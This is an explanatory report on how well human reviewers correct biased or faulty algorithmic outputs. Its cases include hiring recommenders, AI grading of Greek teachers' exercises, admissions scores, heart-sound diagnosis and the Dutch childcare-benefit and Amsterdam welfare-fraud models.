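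The 90% figure is the share of rounds in which participants chose two white candidates and one non-white candidate, not the share of chosen candidates who were white. Overall, participants selected non-white candidates at 0.58 times the rate of white candidates, a ratio like the one used at Jobindex. The lowest possible ratio was 0.5, because participants had to choose at least one non-white candidate. Under moderate bias, the ratio was about 0.71.

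Participants also had little reason to disagree with the AI, because its recommendation was a convenient way to choose which of four equally good candidates to leave out. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate on an AI's recommendation. But many real shortlists include close calls, and if the AI settles most of them in favour of one group, a large disparity can build up without any single decision looking unreasonable.

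Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before screening the CVs, to see whether it would reduce the effect. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status, and employers often use such tests in bias training. It seemed to make choices less stereotyped, and preference for Black or Hispanic candidates in well-paid jobs rose by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. This apparent change was in which jobs people thought suited which groups, and the researchers did not show that the test made anyone less likely to follow the AI. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices.

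Scepticism about the AI helped in some cases. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias followed the usual stereotypes, but by 49% when it ran against them. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people are better at resisting a bias they already know about. Even reviewers who distrust a model might do little to resist it if it disfavours a group for an unfamiliar reason.

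Unbiased recommendations had the clearest benefit, since participants who saw them chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate.

### Balancing the list

An employer could also set the proportions of men and women on the list and leave the choice to people. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this without a real AI system, using more than 4,900 online participants and 14 occupations. Each participant saw eight invented profiles and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The researchers randomly gave each profile a man's or a woman's name, with matching pronouns, so differences in the rest of the profile could not explain an overall preference for one sex.

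If four of the eight candidates are women and gender plays no part, the chance that a participant picks exactly k women is

P(k) = C(4, k) × C(4, 4 − k) / C(8, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. By this formula, about 1.4 participants in 100 should choose four women. For plumbers, software engineers and eight other occupations, the choices were close to what the formula predicts. Only 3.5% of American plumbers were women at the time, so participants apparently did not carry the imbalance of the occupation into their choices once the list was balanced.

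Some gender preferences persisted. Women received 60% of the places for obstetrician-gynaecologists, where 16 participants in 100 picked four women, and 58% of the places for nannies. These preferences came mainly from female participants and remained when women made up 25% or 75% of the list. Peng and colleagues also report a preference for men when participants chose dermatologists and urologists. The evidence for urologists is weak, because women still received 47% of the places and the statistical result depends almost entirely on six participants who chose no women.

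Some of these preferences are not prejudices that employers should train people out of. Participants often explained that a friend might feel more comfortable with a female gynaecologist. That preference is about care as well as women's ability, though the same explanation is harder to apply to nannies.

A reviewer who ignores gender adds no bias but passes on any imbalance in the list. If they choose four people from a list of two women and six men, they will choose one woman on average. In most of the occupations that Peng and colleagues tested, balancing the list was enough to equalise the outcome, but asking reviewers to be fair would not have been.

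### Better advice and less effort

Reviewers can correct a list only if they read the CVs, and more accurate AI may discourage them from doing so. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, proposes a simple model of this. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and checking a CV thoroughly costs C but always gives the right answer. If p is the probability that the candidate is good after seeing the AI's advice, the recruiter will check only when

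C < p < 1 − C.

With C at 0.2, the recruiter reads the CV only if the probability is still between 20% and 80% after the AI's advice. In the model, more accurate advice can lead to worse decisions because it pushes more candidates outside that range, so the recruiter checks fewer of them and misses the errors that remain.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applicants each for a software job. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so he knew who met the standard. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters who had an AI knew how accurate it was.

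| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per CV | 20 | about 30 | about 19 |
| Advice followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

The weaker AI led recruiters to spend about ten seconds longer on each CV than without AI. The better AI did not, and recruiters followed its advice more often. The effect on time is clear, but the difference in correct decisions between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a second measure that also counted their confidence, but that difference was only borderline significant.

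This does not mean that employers should buy worse software. Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the 85% accurate AI would have done much better without the recruiters, whose changes lowered its accuracy to about 74%. Overruling it in the wrong cases was a bigger problem than relying on it too much. The model's assumption that a careful check always gives the right answer also fits poorly with recruiters who were right 72% of the time on their own. Collins adds that the instructions contained warmer praise for the better AI as well as a higher accuracy figure, so the recruiters may have responded to the praise. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but has more confidence in the result on time and effort.

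Dell'Acqua measured accuracy, not differences between groups, so his experiment cannot show whether hiring becomes less fair when recruiters put in less effort. But it gives Jobindex a reason for caution. Jobindex's recruiters still find most of their candidates by searching. If a better recommender led them to stop searching and rely on its list, the recommender's remaining bias would matter more, even if that bias were smaller than before.

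### Why the results differ

Other evidence gives little support to the idea that the results in Denmark and the Washington experiment differ because professionals resist biased advice and amateurs do not. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported from the same research that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. People who ignore advice avoid passing on its bias, but they also miss the benefit of fairer advice and still act on their own preferences. The Lab's later summary (2025) found that the "fair" AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it.

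The options available to reviewers seem to matter more than who the reviewers were. Jobindex recruiters could leave the list and search a large database. Participants in the Washington experiment could not look for other candidates and had to favour one group in every round. They also had about a minute for each suitable CV. Jobindex recruiters had no fixed time limit, although Kaya and Bogers think heavy workloads may explain why the ratio fell in some months.

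The candidates differed too. Real applicants vary in experience and skills, so a recruiter has reasons unrelated to gender to reject a recommendation. If the model underrates certain women, a recruiter who looks for the best candidate will choose more of them than the model did. Wilson and colleagues deliberately removed those differences. Their participants could correct the bias only by noticing a pattern in the recommendations and deciding to act against it, which is much harder within a few rounds.

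Hiding candidates' names stopped Jobindex recruiters from using them to favour men, but it also made it harder to see that a list contained few women. Nobody has tested the same recruiters with names shown and hidden, so how this affected their use of the list is unknown.

Part of the contrast comes from different baselines. In the Washington experiment, people without AI treated the groups about equally, and biased AI made their choices worse. At Jobindex, recruiters without the list already contacted women at 0.813 times the rate of men, so they had more room to improve. The results look similar if the comparison includes only candidates taken from the list. In both settings, whether the recommendations were severely biased or only lopsided, people who saw them made choices that fell between the AI's and those of people without AI. At Jobindex, the ratios were 0.710 for the list, 0.791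 for recruiters' picks from it and 0.813 for recruiters who didn't use it, though the last figure comes from different jobs.

Human review is therefore a risky substitute for fixing the list. Limited evidence suggests that doing both works better. The IEEE Computer Society's *A New Standard for Ethical Hiring* (2025) describes Christopher Harris's study of age bias, which found that combining human review with software for detecting and reducing bias worked better than either alone. The summary gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

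Reviewers may also have trouble seeing that a list needs correcting. Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities*, argue from a review of research that AI can hide inequality in hiring while making the process look more legitimate. At Jobindex, the word "recommended" beside a name partly reflects who answered recruiters' messages in the past, but it looks like a judgement of merit, and recruiters cannot tell the difference from the ranking.

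Recruiters at any one company also cannot see some of the harm. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes a study of 3.4 million people who applied for jobs at 150 employers, all of which used screening software from the same vendor. The researchers found racial bias and that the software rejected the same people wherever they applied. A recruiter who carefully reviews a rejected application might rescue that candidate for one job, but she cannot know that the same software has recommended rejecting him at every other employer he applied to.

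## Teachers, admissions readers and doctors checking AI output

Recruiters often cannot tell that a list of candidates is wrong, but Greek teachers in a 2026 experiment had everything they needed on the screen to correct an unfairly low mark. They still made up only about half of the shortfall, and slightly less when they believed an AI had given the mark. Admissions readers at an American university made much the same decisions whichever of two scores they saw. Doctors followed a failing AI and made mistakes that they did not make on their own.

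### A wrong mark on a simple exercise

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers to review a deliberately wrong mark. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark, and told the rest that an AI grading system had given it.

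In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved 2. A teacher could find the right mark by doubling the number of correct answers.

The researchers measured what they call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

A teacher who left the 5 in place would have a gap of 3. The table shows the averages.

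| Mark shown | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For harsh marks, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% (p = 0.003). This estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is imprecise, but a combined analysis found that the label mattered more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

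Whether teachers thought a mark came from a colleague or an AI accounts for a small part of the problem. Most of it came from teachers staying close to whatever mark they saw first. On average, they removed about 54% of the harsh error when they thought a colleague had made it and 47% when they thought an AI had. They removed even less of the lenient error (36% and 40%, respectively).

It is less clear why the label mattered. After entering their marks, teachers rated the grader on ability, responsibility and three other qualities. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers let harsh AI marks stand largely because the AI seemed competent, perhaps because strictness looks like expertise. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, even when its mark was harsh. The technology site Silicon Canals suggests that teachers who had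 already accepted a mark may have rated its source more highly to justify their decision.

The title of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reverses the attitudes of the teachers in the experiment. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said the most surprising finding was the contrast between what teachers said about AI and how they behaved (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). The university also states that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The effect was statistically significant only in those groups, but according to the paper some of the estimates overlap, so the groups may not really differ.

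### When harsh errors fall on one group

The "grading fairness gap" measures how far a mark is from the correct one, though the name is easy to mistake for a disparity between groups. The experiment did not compare students from different backgrounds. The gap is relevant to inequality only if an AI marks some groups too harshly more often than others.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested an AI model on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Within each quality band set by the test's own ratings, the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish than to those whose first language was Japanese, Korean or Chinese. It placed 51% of the weak essays by the European-language writers in the middle band. Its accuracy for East Asian writers was lowest on strong essays, as one would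 expect if it marked them down. A teacher who left both kinds of error uncorrected would favour the European-language writers on weak and strong essays alike.

The size of the effect depends on how much teachers correct. Suppose an AI gives marks three points too low to 20% of Eastside pupils' work and 10% of Westside pupils', and marks the rest correctly. Without review, Eastside pupils lose 0.6 points on average and Westside pupils 0.3, a gap of 0.3 points. If teachers behave as they did in the experiment and leave correct marks alone, the gap falls to about 0.16. If they responded to the AI as they would to a colleague, it would fall to about 0.14.

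About half of the disparity would therefore remain even if teachers corrected errors equally well for both groups. More would probably remain in a real classroom, where teachers have no list of correct answers.

Teachers may also treat the groups differently. In *Teacher Biases and AI* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali describe a plan to test this with 3,000 teachers. They planned to randomly vary the student's name on identical work and whether the teacher had no AI, an ordinary chatbot, or an assistant designed to be fair or harsh. The design could show whether teachers accept a harsh recommendation more readily for some students than for others.

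Teachers may sometimes depart from the "fair" mark on purpose. In comments on the Greek experiment, teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home. One asked how to grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. A teacher who raised her mark for that reason would count as less accurate, much as Virginia's judges did when they were lenient to young defendants.

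### Two scores for the same applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether an algorithm's score changed college admissions decisions, which did not require knowing the correct decision. The experiment involved an American university that received 19,545 applications in its 2022 regular cycle and admitted 5.4% of them. Readers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, predicting its chance of admission. The university used the score to direct readers' attention and set no cut-off for acceptance or rejection.

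The researchers built two models the same way but trained one on one year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to display. This let them estimate the effect of a higher score without giving anyone a score they knew to be worse.

Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, about 4.4% got in when readers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Larger disagreements between the models did not have consistently larger effects.

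Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the readers saw largely did not affect their decisions. The data rule out an effect of much more than one percentage point. But when only 4% of applicants get in, an extra point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, so the experiment does not rule out an effect that would matter to applicants. The estimates by group are even less precise. For applicants from underrepresented minorities, the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% range from a fall of about 0.9 to a rise of about 4.

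Even a true zero could mean that readers ignored the scores rather than corrected the models. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but the models were trained to predict this university's decisions, so the same pattern would appear if no reader looked at a score.

The experiment also tested only the differences between two models. If past readers had undervalued applicants from poor schools, both models could have learned the same bias, and switching between their scores would not reveal it. The choice of training years affected groups differently. The model trained on two years scored first-generation students and underrepresented minorities about half a step higher on the ten-step scale than the other model did. A reader who saw only one score could not know that training on different years would have produced a different score.

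### Doctors using an AI that gets worse

Medicine relies heavily on human review of AI outputs. According to BMJ (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve these outputs before anyone acts on them.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI going wrong. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Participants learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. The researchers set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten, and zero for the last ten.

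Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the figure rose to 37.5%.

The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so participants could be right only by overriding it. Their 58% accuracy is therefore also the share of its errors they caught, and tossing a coin would have caught half. In the first block, when the AI worked well, participants added mistakes and did worse than the AI alone.

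Half the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. This common remedy for automation bias did not help overall. In the last block, this group got 52% correct, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, but results varied enough within each group that chance could explain the difference.

The answers this group gave before seeing the AI did not become less accurate over the four blocks, so neither tiredness nor harder recordings seem to explain the fall. From the second block on, participants often gave up a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI, and their final answers were less accurate than their unaided ones.

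Participants also became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. The results from the last block are harder to interpret because the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that the system was broken. The mismatch itself may have confused people, regardless of the AI's advice.

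### Does it help to judge first?

Other evidence on judging before seeing the AI's answer is mixed, partly because seeing a good answer early helps. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to use a version of GPT-4 either from the start of a case or after writing their own assessment. Clinicians who used it from the start scored 85% on average, and those who used it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who used it from the start did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI performed at least as well as the clinicians who used it, so this trial provides little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong.

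In the same study, clinicians who judged the case before consulting the AI pasted their answers into the chat along with the case details. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the clinicians' answers influenced it, which would make its opinion less useful as a check.

Two experiments compared patient groups, and in both, doctors answered before they saw the AI's advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched an actor describe chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. Advice from GPT-4 raised the physicians' accuracy from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. The gap, which here favoured the Black patient, stayed about the same. But the experiment used a single case,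 with 25 physicians in each group.

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin when they worked alone. Suggestions from an AI that was about equally accurate across skin tones raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third, but widened the gap between light and dark skin among the primary-care doctors.

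A fair model and an independent first judgement therefore did not prevent a wider disparity. One plausible reason is that doctors who have seen less disease on dark skin are less able to recognise when a suggestion about it is right. Primary-care doctors who saw mostly white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin before they got any advice. Reviewers can be better at judging one group than another, and the catch rates and wrong-override rates in the earlier arithmetic may differ between groups as a result.

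### Expertise and the means to check

Professional training offers, at best, some protection against misleading AI advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that such advice cut accuracy from 51% to 44% among professionals on a dermatology task, and from 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art. The professionals' accuracy fell less, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

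Doctors handled bad advice better in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), which tested 228 critical-care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When physicians saw a single recommended treatment, 56% of their choices were ones an expert panel rated optimal. Always following the recommendation would have lowered that to 32%. Physicians without advice made optimal choices 47% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 56%.

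These physicians chose the AI's exact plan more often than unaided doctors did, whether it was good or poor. But when it was poor, they were more likely to pick a neighbouring plan, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and those plans were often better. The heart-sound task offered only "normal" and "abnormal", so a doctor who doubted the AI had no intermediate answer to choose.

The sepsis physicians also had a whole case to reason about, as did the Allegheny screeners, who could open the records behind a faulty score. Reviewers need some evidence that does not come from the AI so that they can check its answer. They also need reasons to trust that evidence over the AI, because the Greek teachers and the doctors who made their own judgment first had such evidence and still deferred to the AI. Telling reviewers only that the AI is 96% accurate gives them a reason to trust it over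 their own evidence.

Reviewers could learn when to trust themselves if they found out which of their overrides were right. But a doctor who sees a few cases a day would be slow to notice an AI's accuracy falling from 90% to 60%. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such a drop, because they can track results over many patients and compare subgroups. Comparing subgroups would also reveal that an AI had started to fail for patients with dark skin while its average accuracy hardly changed.

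## Caseworkers and welfare-fraud models in the Netherlands

Officials at the Dutch tax authority reviewed childcare benefit applications selected by a risk model, but nobody told them why it had selected those applications. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model for its own welfare applications and tested it much more thoroughly, but abandoned it after a live pilot in 2023.

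### How the tax authority chose files to review

Childcare benefit refunds up to 96% of the cost of registered childcare for the poorest families and a third for the richest. The tax authority pays in advance, usually before checking anything, and reclaims any excess later. This leaves the scheme open to abuse. The authority began to focus more on fraud in 2011, and increased that focus after a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

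In 2013 it began using a risk model. The Dutch data-protection authority (AP) investigated the model and published its findings in 2020 in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The process worked roughly as follows:

1. The tax authority trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
2. Training produced a scorecard, which gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare.
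3. Each month the model used the scorecard to give every new or changed application a score between 0 and 1.
4. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials for review. (The tax authority also said that officials in principle reviewed everything above 0.8.)

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The head of the benefits department said that not being Dutch raised the score, though never enough by itself to make it high. The AP could confirm from the scorecards that the model used this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, but the tax authority said its use began in 2013.

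The model counted people with a Dutch and a second passport as Dutch, though accounts of the scandal often get this wrong. O'Sullivan (2026), for example, writes in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the system penalised dual nationality. The tax authority did hold data on second nationalities, which it had no right to keep.

Nationality is relevant to the scheme because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the Netherlands legally. But the model had no indicator for legal residence and used citizenship instead. The AP concluded that this was unnecessary and discriminatory. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that the AP later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

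Officials also used nationality independently of the model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the authority investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Civil servants referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". The people who were supposed to correct the model's mistakes therefore worked in an organisation that already treated foreign origin as a sign of fraud.

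### What the reviewing official knew

The official who opened a selected file could hold back payment, ask the parent for evidence and label the application fraudulent. The official knew that the system had selected the file but could not see which indicators had produced the score, and so could not discount a score that rested partly on nationality. There was some case for hiding the indicators, because an official who learned that a file had scored highly because the parent was foreign might have examined it more harshly. Allegheny's screeners also got no explanation of the score, but they had a new allegation to weigh against it.

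Parents could not make up for the missing check. Amnesty International found that the authority often did not answer when parents asked which information was wrong or which document was missing.

The authority also had a financial reason to find fraud. It had to recover enough money to pay for its new detection methods, and clearing a family brought in none.

### From a missing signature to a debt

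Better review of individual files would not have prevented much of the damage, because the rules punished small errors as harshly as fraud. If a parent had not signed the childcare contract, or had paid their own share of the costs late, the authority could reclaim everything it had paid them and stop future payments. An official could correctly apply these rules to a missing signature and still leave the family owing tens of thousands of euros.

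The rules hurt poorer families most, whatever their score. Suppose two families each spend €15,000 a year on childcare and forget a signature. The poorer family, which received 96% of the cost, must repay €14,400, while the richer one, which received a third, must repay €5,000.

The authority applied a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", to anyone it had called a fraudster if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. It did not check whether they had acted intentionally. Parents with this label could not repay in instalments, so both families in the example would have had to pay at once. According to Amnesty International, the authority used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster.

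This is a clear case of reification. The model predicted whether an application was incorrect, which could mean a badly completed form, but by the end of the process the parent was on record as a deliberate fraudster.

In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair described enforcement policies that left little or no room to consider a family's circumstances. The cabinet resigned the following month.

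### The scale of the harm and the state of compensation

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were wrongly accused of fraud over six years. Families lost their homes, jobs and marriages as a result.

The model probably did not select most of them. At 100 files a month, it would have sent officials about 7,200 files in six years. The number may be higher, given the tax authority's other statement about scores above 0.8. But the authority also had a team that investigated whole childcare providers and the parents who used them. The cabinet admitted in 2021 that parents with foreign or dual nationality had been more likely to face investigation. The citizenship indicator cannot explain the extra investigations of dual nationals, since the model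 counted them as Dutch.

By the end of 2025 the government had assessed everyone who had come forward, more than 69,000 people, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000. According to government answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, about 60% received exactly that amount, the average was about €40,400, and the total had passed €1.7 billion. These figures imply roughly 42,000 recognised victims.

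That number is disputed. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about this, which delayed help for real victims. The ministry is not asking for the money back.

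Parents who lost more than they have received can claim further damages, and the government aims to make all of them an offer by the end of 2027. The foundation that handles most of these claims settles about 300 a month but would need to settle at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Some affected families also had children taken into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the government had promised to reassess all of those files but is not doing so for now. In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one affected parent's children, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*.

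### Did the model learn from its own selections?

Critics of fraud models often describe a loop in which selection leads to investigation, investigation leads to a record of fraud, and that record leads to more selection. The Dutch evidence is stronger for some parts of this loop than for others.

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Selection to investigation | Officials reviewed the highest-scoring files and could hold back payment | How many of the accused parents the model had selected |
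| Investigation to record | Officials could label a parent a fraudster for a minor error | That they did so more readily for foreign parents with the same errors |
| Record to next selection | The tax authority kept adding new examples of correct and incorrect applications and retrained the model | That many of these examples came from files the model had selected, and that this raised foreign parents' later scores |

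The last inference is plausible, because closer scrutiny of a group adds to its record, as in Eastside. But when the model was retrained in 2018, citizenship no longer helped to predict incorrect applications and dropped out as an indicator, which is evidence against a loop that only strengthened itself. The tax authority said this happened because clearer information and a better application form had reduced mistakes. Other indicators that differ between Dutch and foreign families may also have taken its place. Nobody can now reconstruct how the loop began, because the authority did not document the model's training before March 2016.

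### Why Amsterdam tried again

Amsterdam began designing its model, called Smart Check, in 2019. A caseworker already reviewed every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, said this meant the city had "wrongly harassed people".

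Smart Check would eventually replace the caseworker who did the first screening, while investigators would still examine each flagged application. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The team avoided several features of the childcare model. Smart Check used a type of algorithm whose workings people can inspect. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not nationality, gender or age. However, the city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any bias in how staff had chosen or judged those cases. The training label, "investigation worthy", was also open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' analysis of the city's data, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an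 unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in their ordinary work.

### Testing and reweighting the model

The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the cases to see which flags were justified, without any consequences for the applicants. The table shows results for the original model.

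| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row across groups, reasoning that needless investigations should burden each group equally.

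This choice was less protective than it sounds. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged about 26% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 35% of the non-Dutch ones. The second rate is higher because innocent people made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

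The model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. When the team examined caseworkers' own choices, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This undermines the assumption that the model had simply copied the caseworkers. Few agencies measure their staff's bias this way before introducing a model.

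To correct the model, the team changed how much each training example counted. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 were worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 were. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83 brings both totals to 50. The other 60 Western applicants then count as about 0.83 each and the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25, which keeps the groups the same size. The model no longer learns that one group is riskier. The method does not show whether the original difference was real or came from biased investigations.

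Afterwards, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But by the measure in the last row of the table, the gap between groups grew, and so did the gap between parents and people without children. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to narrower groups, such as migrant women, and that this would be hard to notice.

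### What the live pilot found

From June to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, as the caseworkers had done.

The model probably flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating, so its cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports suggests that raising the cut-off would have solved this, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of that bias may have been chance, since a difference of 22% would be within the normal margin of error if the applicants were evenly split by sex and the model wrongly flagged about one man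 in ten.

The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse, which took part in the same investigation, writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse is right, the finding that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers depends on their earlier results.

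The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

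### Why one project stopped and the other continued

The officials who reviewed childcare files could not have discovered the model's bias from their own cases. In 2017 the tax authority told the Dutch data protection authority (AP) that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, and it corrected that statement only in April 2019. Until then, parents were contesting decisions one at a time while the tax authority denied that nationality played any part.

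Amsterdam counted how many people in each group the model wrongly flagged and published details of the model, and someone above the caseworkers had the power to end the project. This institutional oversight worked without any caseworker having to notice bias in an individual file. The earlier scandal probably helped, since Groot Wassink knew how much a discriminatory welfare algorithm could damage a government.

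Smart Check passed most of its reviews before the pilot, including those by the city's data-protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte. The main opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates. The city presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and removed some inputs, including age, after it objected. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment because it affected people's fundamental rights. It also argued that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

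The arithmetic supports the council's concern. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 applications would include 30 cases of fraud. If staff flag 7%, or 70 applications, at least 40 of those involve no fraud, even if the screening catches every case. Some of these may contain honest mistakes worth correcting, but a home visit is a harsh way to correct them.

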